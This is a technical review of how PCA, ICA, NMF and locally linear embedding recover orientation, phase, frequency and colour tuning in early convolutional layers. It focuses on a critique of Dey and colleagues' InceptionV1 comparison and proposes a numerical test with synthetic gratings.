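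Narrow tuning changes the loop in another way. If a population has identical tuning curves and evenly spaced preferences, the covariance of two neurons depends only on the difference between their preferred orientations. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines of the preferred orientation, whatever the shape of the tuning curve. They come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The first pair of coordinates is proportional to cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the second to cos 4θ and sin 4θ, and so on. The shape of the tuning curve affects only how much variance each pair has. If the k-th term in the curve's Fourier series is aₖ cos 2kθ, each component of the k-th pair has variance n·aₖ²/4 for n neurons, provided that n is more than twice the highest k. Narrower curves need more Fourier terms, so they spread the variance over more pairs:

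| Tuning curve | Response falls to half at | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos² | 45° from the peak | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| cos⁴ | 33° | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| cos⁸ | 24° | 79% | 20% | 2% |
| cos¹⁶ | 17° | 60% | 29% | 9% |

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same contrast between wide and narrow tuning. With wide tuning, the loop is nearly a circle and two principal components explain most of the variance. With narrow tuning, it bends through many dimensions, and orientations 30° apart can be as far from each other as orientations 90° apart. Components from the second pair are hard to identify by eye. One of them gives vertical and horizontal the same sign and the two diagonals the opposite sign, so a researcher might label it as texture or noise even though it depends only on orientation.

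Rectification also adds Fourier terms. For example, take four neurons of the same orientation with preferred phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which form a quadrature pair and its opposite-sign partners. At fixed strength, their outputs are the positive parts of cos φ, sin φ, −cos φ and −sin φ. If phase is uniform, the PCA eigenvalues are 0.25, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.004. The first two components recover cos φ and sin φ, just as PCA recovered the signed score of a single opposite-sign pair. The third has 15% of the variance and measures the difference between |cos φ| and |sin φ|, which repeats every 180° of phase. An edge can fall anywhere under the filter, so sampling at random positions should make phase nearly uniform, without the uneven statistics that give orientation its preferred axes.

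### Orientation and phase together

Neurons in conv2d0 respond to both orientation and phase, so their activation vectors lie on a surface that combines the two loops. The Gabor formula implies that this surface is not a torus, the doughnut shape in which one angle runs around the ring and the other around the tube. Rotating a filter by 180° changes x′ to −x′, and cos(−2πx′/λ + ψ) equals cos(2πx′/λ − ψ). A filter with orientation θ + 180° and phase ψ is therefore identical to one with orientation θ and phase −ψ.

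Each pattern appears once on a rectangle with orientation from 0° to 180° along the bottom and phase from 0° to 360° up the side, after matching edges are joined. The top edge joins the bottom directly, but the right edge joins the left upside down because phase changes sign there. The result is a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) gives the same rectangle for a set of Gabor filters. *A torus model for optical flow* (2018) likens the difference between a torus and a Klein bottle to the difference between a paper strip joined into a plain cylinder and one joined with a twist into a Möbius band.

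The shape also appears in photographs. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford took high-contrast patches of 3 by 3 pixels, subtracted each patch's mean and equalised contrast. According to *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026), they found that the common patches were concentrated near a curved two-dimensional surface of step edges. Carlsson and colleagues then applied persistent homology, which grows a ball around each data point and checks which loops and cavities persist as the balls overlap. One dense subset of patches formed a circle, and a finer estimate of density revealed a Klein bottle containing that circle. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* reports circle and Klein bottle structure in patches of 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 pixels, slightly larger than a conv2d0 filter. The Klein bottle had appeared in neuroscience earlier. In *Visual cortex*, a 1996 commentary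 subtitled "Looking into a Klein bottle", Swindale suggested that topology may help to explain how the cortex arranges its maps.

The surface only approximates the data. *Move Schedules* (2021) reports that about 60% of high-contrast patches lie in a neighbourhood of the model Klein bottle. That neighbourhood takes up about 21% of the space of normalised patches, so patches are concentrated near the surface, but about 40% lie outside the neighbourhood. The normalisation also removes contrast, which varies freely in a layer's activation vectors.

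A Klein bottle can't fit into three dimensions without crossing itself, so telling every combination of orientation and phase apart takes at least four coordinates, although there are only two attributes. Swapping light and dark in an image patch reverses the sign of every raw score before the ReLU, and so of every weighted sum of those scores. A coordinate that depended on orientation alone wouldn't change, so no direction in the space of raw scores can isolate orientation from phase.

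Rectification makes this possible, because the strength h₊ + h₋ of an opposite-sign pair does not depend on polarity. If image patches are as likely as their negatives, every signed coordinate, such as h₊ − h₋, is uncorrelated with every strength coordinate. PCA on an ideal layer of such pairs would then separate signed components from strength components. The signed components must mix orientation with phase, while the strength components can contrast vertical with horizontal regardless of polarity. The pairs in conv2d0 are only approximate, so the separation there should also be approximate.

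### Spatial frequency and contrast

Spatial frequency does not wrap around, since stripes can keep getting finer. A population of neurons covers the scale with bump-shaped tuning curves that peak at different frequencies. As frequency rises, activity passes from one neuron to the next, so the activation vector follows a curved path with two ends.

Consider an example with three neurons that prefer low, middle and high spatial frequencies. Each responds with 1 at its preferred frequency, ½ one step away and 0 two steps away. For three equally common gratings, one at each frequency, the activation vectors are (1, ½, 0), (½, 1, ½) and (0, ½, 1). The first principal component has weights (0.71, 0, −0.71) and explains 86% of the variance. The gratings score 0.71, 0 and −0.71 on it, so it orders them by frequency. The second component measures the middle neuron's activation, which is high at the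 middle frequency and lower at both ends, so plotting the second component against the first gives an arch.

A single component can therefore track frequency steadily, provided the tuning curves overlap. If each neuron responded only to its own frequency, the two eigenvalues would be equal and PCA could return any axes in the plane. Small filters probably make the curves overlap more. A 7-pixel filter fits a full cycle only at 0.14 cycles per pixel or above, and the pixel grid can't represent more than 0.5. This range is less than two doublings, so broad tuning curves will overlap across much of it. Outside the neurons' range, all the responses fall towards zero and the component no longer puts frequencies in order.

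Contrast is a bigger problem because the score confuses it with frequency. Halving the contrast of the low-frequency grating halves its score from 0.71 to 0.35, which is also the score of some full-contrast grating between low and middle frequency. Dividing one neuron's response by another's would cancel the contrast, but a weighted sum can't do this. In photographs, coarse patterns also tend to have more contrast than fine ones, so a component can follow both frequency and contrast.

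The same problem arises for orientation. If a contrast r multiplies all four responses in the earlier example, the circle becomes a cone with its tip at zero. A new contrast component, with equal weights on the four neurons, has variance Var(r), while the two orientation components each have variance E[r²]/4. The contrast component ranks first once the standard deviation of r exceeds 0.58 times its mean. The leading component then carries no information about orientation, even though the neurons are purely orientation-tuned.

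### Colour contrasts in a plane

Of the four properties, colour opponency fits a straight line best. An opposite-sign pair of neurons has one neuron for red minus green and another for green minus red. Along the direction that gives their signed score, a uniform patch changes from red through paler reds to grey, then through pale greens to green. No value repeats, and the grey midpoint is a colour that a photograph can contain. Contrast strength doesn't make the coordinate ambiguous either, since distance from grey is part of what it measures.

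This works for one contrast at a time. A uniform patch has three values, for red, green and blue. Brightness accounts for one dimension, and the other two form a chromatic plane with grey at its centre, where the angle gives hue and the distance from the centre gives saturation. At most two colour axes in this plane can be perpendicular to each other.

Dey and colleagues named four contrasts in conv2d0. If purple is equal parts red and blue, and orange is full red with half as much green, the blue/red line in the plane lies at 30° from red, orange/blue at 46°, green/purple at 120° and green/red at 150°. Only blue/red and green/purple are perpendicular. Blue/red and orange/blue are 16° apart, so they are nearly the same measurement. Other shades would shift these angles, but no choice of shades makes three of the lines perpendicular to one another.

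For signed responses to uniform patches, PCA can thus return at most two chromatic components, which can match at most two of the named contrasts. ICA may return oblique directions, but whitening leaves it only two coordinates in a plane, so it can also return at most two. If a real layer has more than two colour components, they must involve something besides the colour of a uniform patch. This could be spatial arrangement, since vertical and horizontal green/purple borders drive different filters. It could also be rectification, which acts on hue as it does on phase. Neurons that each respond to half of the colour wheel produce extra Fourier components from the same two-dimensional plane.

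### Subspaces and curved surfaces as units

The circle in the four-neuron example has a well-defined plane but no well-defined axes, which suggests treating the plane, or the curve within it, as the unit of analysis. It is more common to start from single directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of how networks store features, defines a representation as linear if its features correspond to directions, and adds that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular features in language models. These are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but that subspace has more than one dimension. If features can have more than one dimension, orientation in the example is one two-dimensional feature, and PCA finds it completely.

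Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a method in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their sparse autoencoder uses a few blocks, each a small subspace, instead of the few single directions used by an ordinary one. The length of the vector within a block measures how strongly a concept is present, and its position shows which version of the concept is present. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so they run PCA on the block's contributions to choose a basis for reading them.

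Fel and colleagues tested the method on the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which respond to more complex shapes than the edge filters of conv2d0. Single neurons covered curve orientation coarsely. Ordinary sparse autoencoder directions filled most of the gaps, but each covered only a narrow range. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for every orientation. When they swept synthetic curves through 360°, the first three Fourier harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. They connect the second harmonic, which repeats every 180°, to earlier reports of curve neurons that respond to two opposite orientations.

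The Fourier argument also predicts several harmonics for any evenly spaced population with fairly narrow tuning. The cos¹⁶ curve in the table gives 60%, 29% and 9%. The harmonics are therefore consistent with a single curved surface, but they don't show that the network treats curve orientation as one unit. Compression provides more direct evidence. In DINOv3, a later vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activation vectors in fewer bits than single directions did, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

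A method that looks for subspaces can find different ones from PCA. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate activation space and divide it so that each vector has a close neighbour within every subspace, which tends to make the subspaces independent. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, they changed one piece of information in the input and measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace. The average score was 0.71 for their method, and 0.38 and 0.32 for two ways of dividing principal components into subspaces of the same sizes. This suggests that PCA can group directions badly as well as choose poor axes, though Huang and Hahn tested only language models.

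Defenders of single directions reply that many short lines can cover a curve. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) took embeddings (vectors that represent text) of the 366 calendar dates and picked out twelve month-related features from a sparse autoencoder. PCA on the strengths of those features alone recovered the curved structure of the year. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. This shows that one-dimensional features can represent a curve, but not that they are its natural parts, because Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspection. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains why the two views are hard to separate. An autoencoder can cover a curve with many directions and still reconstruct it well, and correlations between those directions may not reveal that they belong together.

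Peng and colleagues also tested how stable the directions are when the training texts change. Between 26% and 59% of sparse autoencoder directions had a close match after training on different texts, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). Many of those components had little variance and would be unstable anyway, but the gap is consistent with the circular example, where the data distribution determines PCA's axes.

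A line can still summarize a smooth curve locally, because the curve is nearly straight over a short distance. In the four-neuron example, tilting an edge 5° from vertical lowers cos 2θ by only 1.5% but raises sin 2θ from 0 to 0.17. The diagonal contrast, sin 2θ, is therefore the best direction for detecting small tilts from vertical, not the contrast between vertical and horizontal. It stays within 5% of a straight line for tilts of up to 15° either way. Near 45°, the contrast between vertical and horizontal becomes the best direction, so a neuron in the next layer needs different weights to detect small tilts there.

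## The direct comparison on a synthetic filter bank and on InceptionV1

Only one study appears to have directly compared PCA, ICA and NMF as ways of finding tuning dimensions in early convolutional layers. Dey and colleagues presented it in 2020 at SVRHM, a NeurIPS workshop on vision in humans and machines. They applied the methods to an artificial layer of Gabor filters, then PCA and ICA to conv2d0 and conv2d1 of InceptionV1. ICA found every attribute they were looking for, and PCA missed some. They counted an attribute as found if they recognised it in a row of synthetic images, and didn't measure whether any coordinate follows its attribute.

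### How a component gets its label

The procedure has six steps:

1. Pass a million photographs from ImageNet, the collection that InceptionV1 learned from, through the layer and keep one activation vector from each, at a random position.
2. Fit a decomposition with n components to these vectors.
3. Choose a component and take 32 evenly spaced points between its lowest and highest observed coordinates.
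4. Convert each point back to an activation vector a with the method's inverse transform.
5. For each a, adjust an image until its own activation vectors point in the same direction as a.
6. Look along the row of 32 images and name the attribute that changes.

In step 5, the image maximises the average of this quantity over all positions (i, j):

a · a′ᵢⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖a′ᵢⱼ‖)

Here a′ᵢⱼ is the activation vector that the image produces at position (i, j). The quantity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

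Dey and colleagues adjusted the image through its Fourier coefficients, scaled so that all spatial frequencies have the same energy. At each step, they also applied a small random affine transformation, such as a shift, rotation or change of scale. When they adjusted pixels directly, the images looked like noise. They had no measure of interpretability, so they chose settings like these by judging which images were easiest to interpret.

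The even spacing in step 3 was one of these choices. They also tried spacing the points so that equal numbers of activation vectors fell between neighbours, but most activations are at or near zero, so most of the images came from that region. Even spacing overrepresents extreme values instead. Suppose a coordinate has a Laplace distribution with variance 1. The largest of a million samples will be about 9 standard deviations from the mean, so only six of 32 evenly spaced points will fall within 2 standard deviations, where 94% of the activation vectors lie. Most of the row then shows what rare image patches have in common, and a handful of extreme vectors determine where it ends. A label based on the ends of the row may poorly describe the ordinary variation along the component.

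Phase is a separate problem in step 5, because the target is the same at every position but the phase of a striped image can't be. The filters of conv2d0 move two pixels at a time, and vertical stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel advance half a cycle over that distance, so horizontally neighbouring filter positions get opposite phases. If the target is an edge with dark on the left, these stripes match it at every other position, and swapping light and dark gives practically the same average. We therefore can't tell from regular stripes which polarity the target has, though an image with an uneven profile might work, such as one with sharp dark-to-light steps separated by gradual ramps.

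This difficulty follows from the formula, and Dey and colleagues don't discuss it. They describe the sixth ICA component of conv2d0 as dark/light edges that switch to light/dark edges, so some of their images did show polarity. They also tried matching the target at a single position, which would have fixed the phase there, but found the images harder to interpret. Frequency and orientation are safer to read from the images, because they are the same everywhere in regular stripes.

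### The synthetic filter bank

To test the methods on a layer with known properties, Dey and colleagues built a bank of 28 Gabor filters, the number they count in conv2d0. Each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, as in conv2d0. The weights are the same for red, green and blue, so the bank can't distinguish a colour contrast from a brightness contrast. The envelope is round (γ = 1) with a width of σ = 2 pixels. For each filter, they drew the other three parameters at random from uniform distributions:

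- frequency between 0.2 and 0.3 cycles per pixel
- angle between 0 and 90 degrees
- phase between −90 and 90 degrees

They ran PCA, ICA, NMF and locally linear embedding (LLE), each with three and with six components. The number of components made no difference to which attributes they found:

| Method, with 3 or 6 components | Frequency | Angle | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | found | missed | found |
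| ICA | found | found | found |
| NMF | missed | missed | missed |
| LLE | missed | missed | missed |

They suggest that PCA missed angle because its components have to be orthogonal, and that ICA succeeded because its components don't.

The bank is an easier test than a real layer in one respect, because its filters cover only half the full range of orientation (0 to 90 degrees) and half that of phase (−90 to 90 degrees). Over these halves, a coordinate proportional to cos 2θ falls steadily as orientation θ increases, and one proportional to sin φ rises steadily as phase φ increases. A single component can therefore order the filters by orientation or by phase. No single coordinate could do this over the full ranges, where orientation and phase form loops.

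The earlier example of four orientation-tuned neurons shows how much this helps PCA. With all four neurons, the two leading components had equal variance, so their axes were arbitrary. Without the neuron that prefers 135°, the eigenvalues are 1/4, 1/8 and 0. The first component contrasts vertical with horizontal and explains two-thirds of the variance, so PCA now has a definite axis along which angle changes.

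Phase becomes easier in the same way. For three neurons of one orientation with preferred phases of −90, 0 and 90 degrees, and with image phase distributed uniformly, the first principal component after the ReLU is exactly sin φ and explains 56% of the variance. Given this calculation, PCA's success with phase in the filter bank is expected, but its failure with angle is harder to explain.

The filters in this bank seem to differ much more in the angles they respond to than in the frequencies. A filter's response to stripes at its own frequency falls to half its peak when the stripes turn by about 25 degrees, so the bank's 90-degree range spans three or four such steps. By contrast, a filter at 0.2 cycles per pixel still responds to stripes at 0.3 with between half and two-thirds of its peak strength, depending on its phase. PCA missed angle before frequency, although a method that ranks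 directions by variance might be expected to miss frequency first.

One possible reason is that the bank is small. With three parameters, 28 filters are about enough for a grid with three values of each, and drawing them at random can leave gaps or accidental correlations. With 28 independent draws, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one pair of parameters will correlate more strongly than 0.3 in either direction. If, for example, the finer filters happened to be more steeply tilted, frequency and angle would tend to change together along a component. Dey and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so we can't tell whether PCA would miss angle in a second bank.

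The bank's activations also vary with more than its three parameters. The photographs differ in contrast, and a patch may contain a corner or texture that no single frequency, angle and phase describes. Frequency, angle and phase correctly describe how the filters were designed, but they aren't independent sources in the sense that ICA assumes, so finding all three doesn't show that ICA's model holds.

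### InceptionV1 with 16 components

A real layer has no design parameters to check against, so Dey and colleagues took their expected attributes from the neuron families that Olah's team had identified by hand. They expected the Gabor neurons to give frequency, angle and phase, and the colour-contrast neurons to give four contrasts. They had no expectations for the other families.

They dropped NMF and LLE after the first experiment and ran PCA and ICA on each layer with 16 components:

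| Expected attribute | conv2d0, PCA | conv2d0, ICA | conv2d1, PCA | conv2d1, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | missed | found | found | found |
| Angle | found | found | found | found |
| Phase | found | found | found | found |
| Green/purple | found | found | found | found |
| Orange/blue | found | found | found | found |
| Green/red | missed | found | missed | found |
| Blue/red | found | found | found | found |
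| Total | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The table records whether at least one of the 16 components resembled each attribute. It doesn't count the components that resembled none of them or those that changed two attributes at once, so a method with 7 clear components and 9 unreadable ones would score the same as one with 16 clear components. Dey and colleagues also don't report how much variance each labelled component explains, although they define a tuning dimension by the variance it explains.

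### Whether orthogonality explains what PCA missed

Of angle and frequency, PCA found only frequency in the bank, only angle in conv2d0, and both in conv2d1. Its components are orthogonal in all three layers, so orthogonality can't fully explain what it missed. Orthogonality could still contribute if the directions for angle and frequency overlapped with those for other attributes in some layers but not in others. Measuring the angles between ICA's directions would show whether they do, but Dey and colleagues don't report this.

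With scikit-learn's standard whitening, PCA and ICA with the same number of components keep the same subspace. The angle component that ICA found in the bank is therefore a mixture of PCA's own components, so PCA did not discard it. Suppose one direction u changes frequency and another direction v changes angle. If PCA returns u + v and u − v, the stripes both become finer and rotate along each component. A viewer who notices the change in frequency first may label both components "frequency" and report that angle is missing. Images made along the sum and difference of the two components would show whether this happened.

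Overall contrast is another possible explanation for why PCA missed angle, but it can't be the full explanation either. In photographs, contrast can take up the first principal component, which would leave PCA only two of its three components for the bank's three attributes, and PCA did find two. But PCA still missed angle with six components, which would have left room for all three attributes.

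The green/red contrast fits the orthogonality explanation best, since PCA missed it in both layers. With the shades assumed earlier, blue/red and green/purple are perpendicular in the chromatic plane, so if two orthogonal components match them, the plane can't contain a third for green/red. But the plane can contain at most two components from either method, and ICA matched four contrasts and PCA three.

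The extra colour components must therefore respond to something besides the colour of uniform patches, unless the viewers gave several names to similar changes. The names are coarse, and green/purple and green/red are only 30 degrees apart, so whether PCA "missed" green/red may depend partly on where a viewer draws the line between purple and red. Colour coordinates along each component would settle this, but Dey and colleagues report only the names.

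### Why NMF showed no variation

Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful change along any NMF component. They suggest that the method's restriction to non-negative coordinates could be the reason. But the way they made the images could produce the same result whatever NMF had found.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF* approximates the data by the product WH, with no mean added. Suppose a researcher moves along the k-th component and leaves the other coordinates at zero. Every point then converts to

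x = s·hₖ

where hₖ is the k-th row of H and s is the coordinate. All these activation vectors are multiples of one vector. The image step compares only directions, so the target is the same for every positive s:

(s·hₖ · a′) / (‖s·hₖ‖ ‖a′‖) = (hₖ · a′) / (‖hₖ‖ ‖a′‖)

The 32 images can then differ only through chance variation in the optimisation. If the lowest coordinate is zero, the first target has no direction, so its cosine is undefined.

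PCA and ICA avoid this because their inverse transforms add the mean. Their targets have the form m + s·a, whose direction changes with s. For example, with a mean of (1, 1) and a component (0.71, −0.71), moving from s = −1 to s = 1 takes the target from about (0.3, 1.7) to (1.7, 0.3) and its angle from 80 to 10 degrees. The gradual sequences seen for PCA and ICA depend on this added mean. Without it, each component would have only two target directions, a and −a, however many points were sampled.

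This explanation of NMF's failure is an inference from the method as Dey and colleagues describe it, and assumes that they left the other coordinates at zero and used the library's inverse transform unchanged. They don't say that they left the other coordinates at zero, but they write that points near zero along a PCA or ICA component represent the mean activation vector. That is true only if the other coordinates are also zero, and they probably treated NMF the same way. If they had held the other NMF coordinates at their average values, the target's direction could have changed along the component, and the explanation wouldn't apply.

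Running the image step again would test the inference. If it is right, the images along an NMF component should look alike when the other coordinates are zero, even for a layer in which NMF has found clear parts, but should change when the other coordinates are set to their averages. A simpler display would show one image per part, since an NMF part is a pattern that can be present in different amounts. To show an attribute changing, a researcher could move from one part to another along (1 − t)hᵢ + t·hⱼ, with t going from 0 to 1. If the two parts respond to edges at neighbouring angles, the images might show the edge turning from one angle to the other.

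The NMF result therefore describes these pictures and provides little evidence about the decomposition. In the earlier example of the four orientation-tuned neurons, NMF covered the circle of orientations with overlapping components. If it did the same in the filter bank, no single component would have been an axis of angle, but the components together would still have described angle.

### How locally linear embedding produced images

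LLE's failure is hard to interpret for a different reason. Step 4 needs an inverse transform to turn a point in the embedding back into an activation vector, and LLE has no natural one. scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.LocallyLinearEmbedding* can fit the embedding and place new activation vectors in it, but has no method for the inverse.

Dey and colleagues used scikit-learn and write only that they applied an inverse transform. They could have taken the activation vector of the nearest point in the embedding, averaged the vectors of several neighbours, or trained a second model to predict activation vectors from embedding coordinates. These methods would give different images. With the nearest-point method, for instance, a small step along a coordinate can switch to an unrelated photograph, so the image may change abruptly.

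Dey and colleagues report that the LLE images were very different from one another but followed no apparent pattern. Abrupt switching would look like this, but so would an embedding that had failed to organise the activation vectors by frequency, angle or phase. The sampled points, with the other coordinates at zero, may also have been far from any real data. The result also depends on how many neighbours LLE uses, which they don't report; scikit-learn's default is five.

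It's also unclear how they fitted LLE to a million vectors, if they used all of them. The library's dense solver isn't recommended for large problems, and here it would need a million-by-million matrix, which takes up 8 terabytes in double precision. They could have made the problem manageable by using the library's other solver, which can work with a sparse matrix, or by taking a smaller sample. Until someone repeats the test with a stated inverse and sample size, the LLE row in the bank's table is best left out of the comparison.

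### How much weight the judgements can bear

Each "found" in the two tables is a yes-or-no judgement by the authors, who knew which attributes they hoped to see. They acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias and include the images in an appendix and an online viewer so that readers can judge for themselves. The appendix shows only six of the 32 images for each component to keep the figures readable. It includes images for NMF and LLE with three components but not with six.

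The expectations also influenced the method. Dey and colleagues write that they compared versions of the method by how well the results matched the attributes they had hypothesised. Their example comparing ways of spacing the points uses an ICA component. If they chose the settings mainly by looking at ICA's images, those settings may suit ICA better than PCA. They don't describe keeping a separate set of images for the final comparison.

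With 16 components to look through, a lenient viewer is likely to find most of the attributes by chance. If a component with no particular meaning has a 10% chance of resembling any given attribute, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Such components would match 5.7 of the seven attributes on average, about the same as PCA's scores of five and six. With a 2% chance, the average would be only 1.9, and PCA's scores would be well above it. Nobody has measured this rate, so the scores can't be compared with chance.

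Dey and colleagues report no control for how often viewers find attributes along arbitrary axes. A random rotation of the whitened coordinates would provide one, since it keeps the same 16-dimensional subspace but makes the axes within it arbitrary. If viewers found six or seven attributes along random axes too, ICA's perfect score would mean little.

The study also needs a comparison with single neurons. The expected attributes came from labels that Olah's team had given to individual neurons, so the layer already contained neurons that people had described as green/purple or blue/red contrasts. Moving from the mean activation vector along one of those neurons' axes might produce an equally convincing colour sequence without any decomposition. The study shows that ICA's directions can reproduce what people had learned by examining neurons, but not that they describe a layer better than the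 neurons do.

Across both experiments, PCA and ICA differ in only five cells: angle in the filter bank at two settings, frequency in conv2d0, and green/red in both InceptionV1 layers. ICA did better in all five. If each cell were an independent coin toss, the chance of all five favouring the same method would be one in 16. But the two bank settings use the same filters, and the green/red misses may have a common cause. If the five cells amount to three independent results, the chance would be one in four. The results are therefore consistent but weak evidence that ICA would do better on another network or filter bank.

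### A numerical test

A researcher could use synthetic gratings to replace the judgements with measurements. They would fit the decompositions to photographs as before, then show the layer several thousand gratings with known frequency, orientation, phase and contrast, and record each component's coordinate. This requires no image optimisation, so it avoids both the phase problem in step 5 and NMF's identical targets. The researcher could also test LLE, because scikit-learn can place new activation vectors in its embedding.

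For recovery by a single component, a suitable measure is the share of a coordinate's variance that one attribute explains on its own:

S = Var(E[s | attribute]) / Var(s)

For each attribute, S is the variance of the coordinate s after averaging over all gratings with the same value of that attribute, divided by the total variance of s. If a component depends only on orientation, S is 1 for orientation and 0 for every other attribute. If it is an equal mixture of two independent parts, one driven by frequency and the other by orientation, S is 0.5 for each. PCA's suspected mixture of frequency and angle in the bank would show up in this way.

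Contrast lowers S even for a component that responds purely to orientation. If the coordinate is r·cos 2θ and the contrast r is uniform between 0 and 1, S is 0.75 for orientation. Researchers should therefore also report S at fixed contrast. Some components will also have a low S for each attribute on its own. For example, the coordinate cos φ · cos 2θ depends entirely on phase and orientation, but it averages to zero over either one. Computing S for pairs of attributes would identify such cases.

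A component can have a high S without putting the attribute in order. For orientation, cos 2θ has an S of 1 but gives 45° and 135° the same value. Rank correlation, which measures how steadily one quantity rises or falls with another, detects this. For cos 2θ it is −1 over angles from 0° to 90° and 0 over the full 180°, so the gratings need to cover the full ranges even when the filters don't.

To measure joint recovery, the researcher would use regression to predict cos 2θ and sin 2θ, frequency, and, at each orientation, cos φ and sin φ from all n coordinates together. The accuracy on gratings left out of the fit shows how much of each attribute the full set of components retains. With ordinary linear regression, PCA and ICA must score the same at equal n, so any advantage for ICA has to appear in the single-component measures.

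The comparison should also include:

- single neurons and a thousand random rotations of the whitened coordinates, to show what scores arbitrary axes get
- at least a hundred filter banks with different random seeds, to show how often PCA misses angle and how often it misses some other attribute
- banks with angles up to 180 degrees and phases up to 360, so that both attributes form complete loops and opposite-sign pairs can occur
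- several runs of FastICA on different samples of photographs, to show whether the same directions return

For InceptionV1, coloured patches and coloured gratings would extend the test to opponency. The patches would give a direct measurement, in degrees, of each component's axis in the chromatic plane, which Dey and colleagues only named. The gratings would show whether the extra colour components depend on orientation or phase.

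People could still judge the images, but without knowing which method produced them. Dey and colleagues estimate that interpreting each component takes about two minutes, so the 100 components in their two experiments, 36 for the bank and 64 for InceptionV1, would take one viewer a little over three hours. It would be practical to have several viewers label shuffled components from PCA, ICA and random rotations, and to measure how often they agree.

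No one appears to have published an independent replication of the 2020 comparison, or a later test of PCA against ICA on a filter bank with known parameters. Dey's 2021 master's thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, presents the 2020 result again and adds a second study, which uses an improved way of making the images and compares principal components with neurons in AlexNet. The group's later paper, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues), also compares the two in AlexNet.

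In the closest later work with a controlled stimulus, Fel and colleagues ran a sweep of synthetic curves on InceptionV1's curve detectors. But they studied a more complex attribute and used a block-structured sparse autoencoder, so their result doesn't show whether ICA separates frequency from angle in conv2d0.

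## Evidence from decomposing natural images

Researchers applied PCA and ICA to photographs long before anyone used them to look for tuning dimensions in a network. In those studies, each row of the data table is a small image patch and each column is one pixel value. A 7-by-7 colour patch gives 147 numbers, as many as a conv2d0 filter has weights. Each component is a pattern of pixel weights, which a person can look at directly without optimising an image.

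These patterns are relevant to conv2d0 because trained first layers contain filters that resemble some of them. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compares AlexNet's first-layer filters with the independent and principal components of 100,000 ImageNet patches. The filters look like the independent components, which are short stripes at particular angles. The principal components instead spread over the whole patch. However, the comparison is with single neurons, and a tuning direction usually combines several, so the patch results don't establish what ICA finds in a layer's activations.

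### Greyscale patches

Photographs have roughly the same statistics at every position, so the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them. The eigenvectors are then sines and cosines, as with evenly spaced orientation-tuned neurons, but here they appear as stripes that fill the patch. Variance falls steeply as spatial frequency rises, so PCA puts coarse patterns first and fine ones last.

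Phase and orientation are less well determined. The sine and cosine of one striped pattern have equal variance, so PCA can return any phase. If photographs contain equal amounts of the two diagonals, stripes tilted left and right have equal variance too, and PCA may return their sum:

cos(ω(x + y)) + cos(ω(x − y)) = 2 cos ωx · cos ωy

This is a checkerboard, which has a frequency but no single orientation.

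PCA also can't detect edges as such, because it uses only pairwise correlations between pixels. Any patch is a sum of striped patterns, each with an amplitude and a phase, and an edge appears where the phases line up. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) point out in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that when statistics don't depend on position, the amplitudes fix all the pairwise correlations and the phases affect only higher-order ones. They illustrate this by combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, and the reverse. Each hybrid looks like a noisy version of the photograph that supplied the phases.

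Three studies in the late 1990s applied methods that use higher-order statistics to natural images. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse coding model on patches of natural scenes. The model rebuilds each patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. The learned patterns were localised (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented, and band-pass (sensitive to a limited range of frequencies). Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) have the same three properties.

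Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied an ICA algorithm to natural scenes in 1997 and compared its filters with those from PCA and another whitening method. The ICA filters were localised and oriented, and their outputs were sparser than those of the other two. In 1998, Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf compared ICA filters with recordings from simple cells in macaque monkeys. The filters and cells matched well in length, aspect ratio and how narrowly they were tuned to orientation and frequency. But most of the ICA filters preferred frequencies close to the finest scale that the pixel grid allows, while the cells' preferred frequencies covered a much wider range.

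On image patches, PCA sorts its components by frequency, while ICA components hardly vary in frequency. Dey and colleagues reported almost the opposite in conv2d0, where ICA found frequency and PCA did not. This is a good reason not to use patch results to predict results for activations.

PCA does better on image patches if its components are judged jointly rather than one at a time. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Heidemann that applied PCA to patches faded towards the edges by a Gaussian window. No single principal component looked like a Gabor filter, but groups of components together spanned Gabor-like filters similar to those found by ICA.

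### What carries over to a layer's activations

Before the ReLU, the scores of a first layer are linear functions of the image patch, y = Wx, where each row of W is a filter. If W is invertible, whitening the scores gives a rotated copy of the whitened patches, so ICA finds the same sources in both. PCA depends on how its inputs are scaled, so the principal components of the scores can differ considerably from those of the patches.

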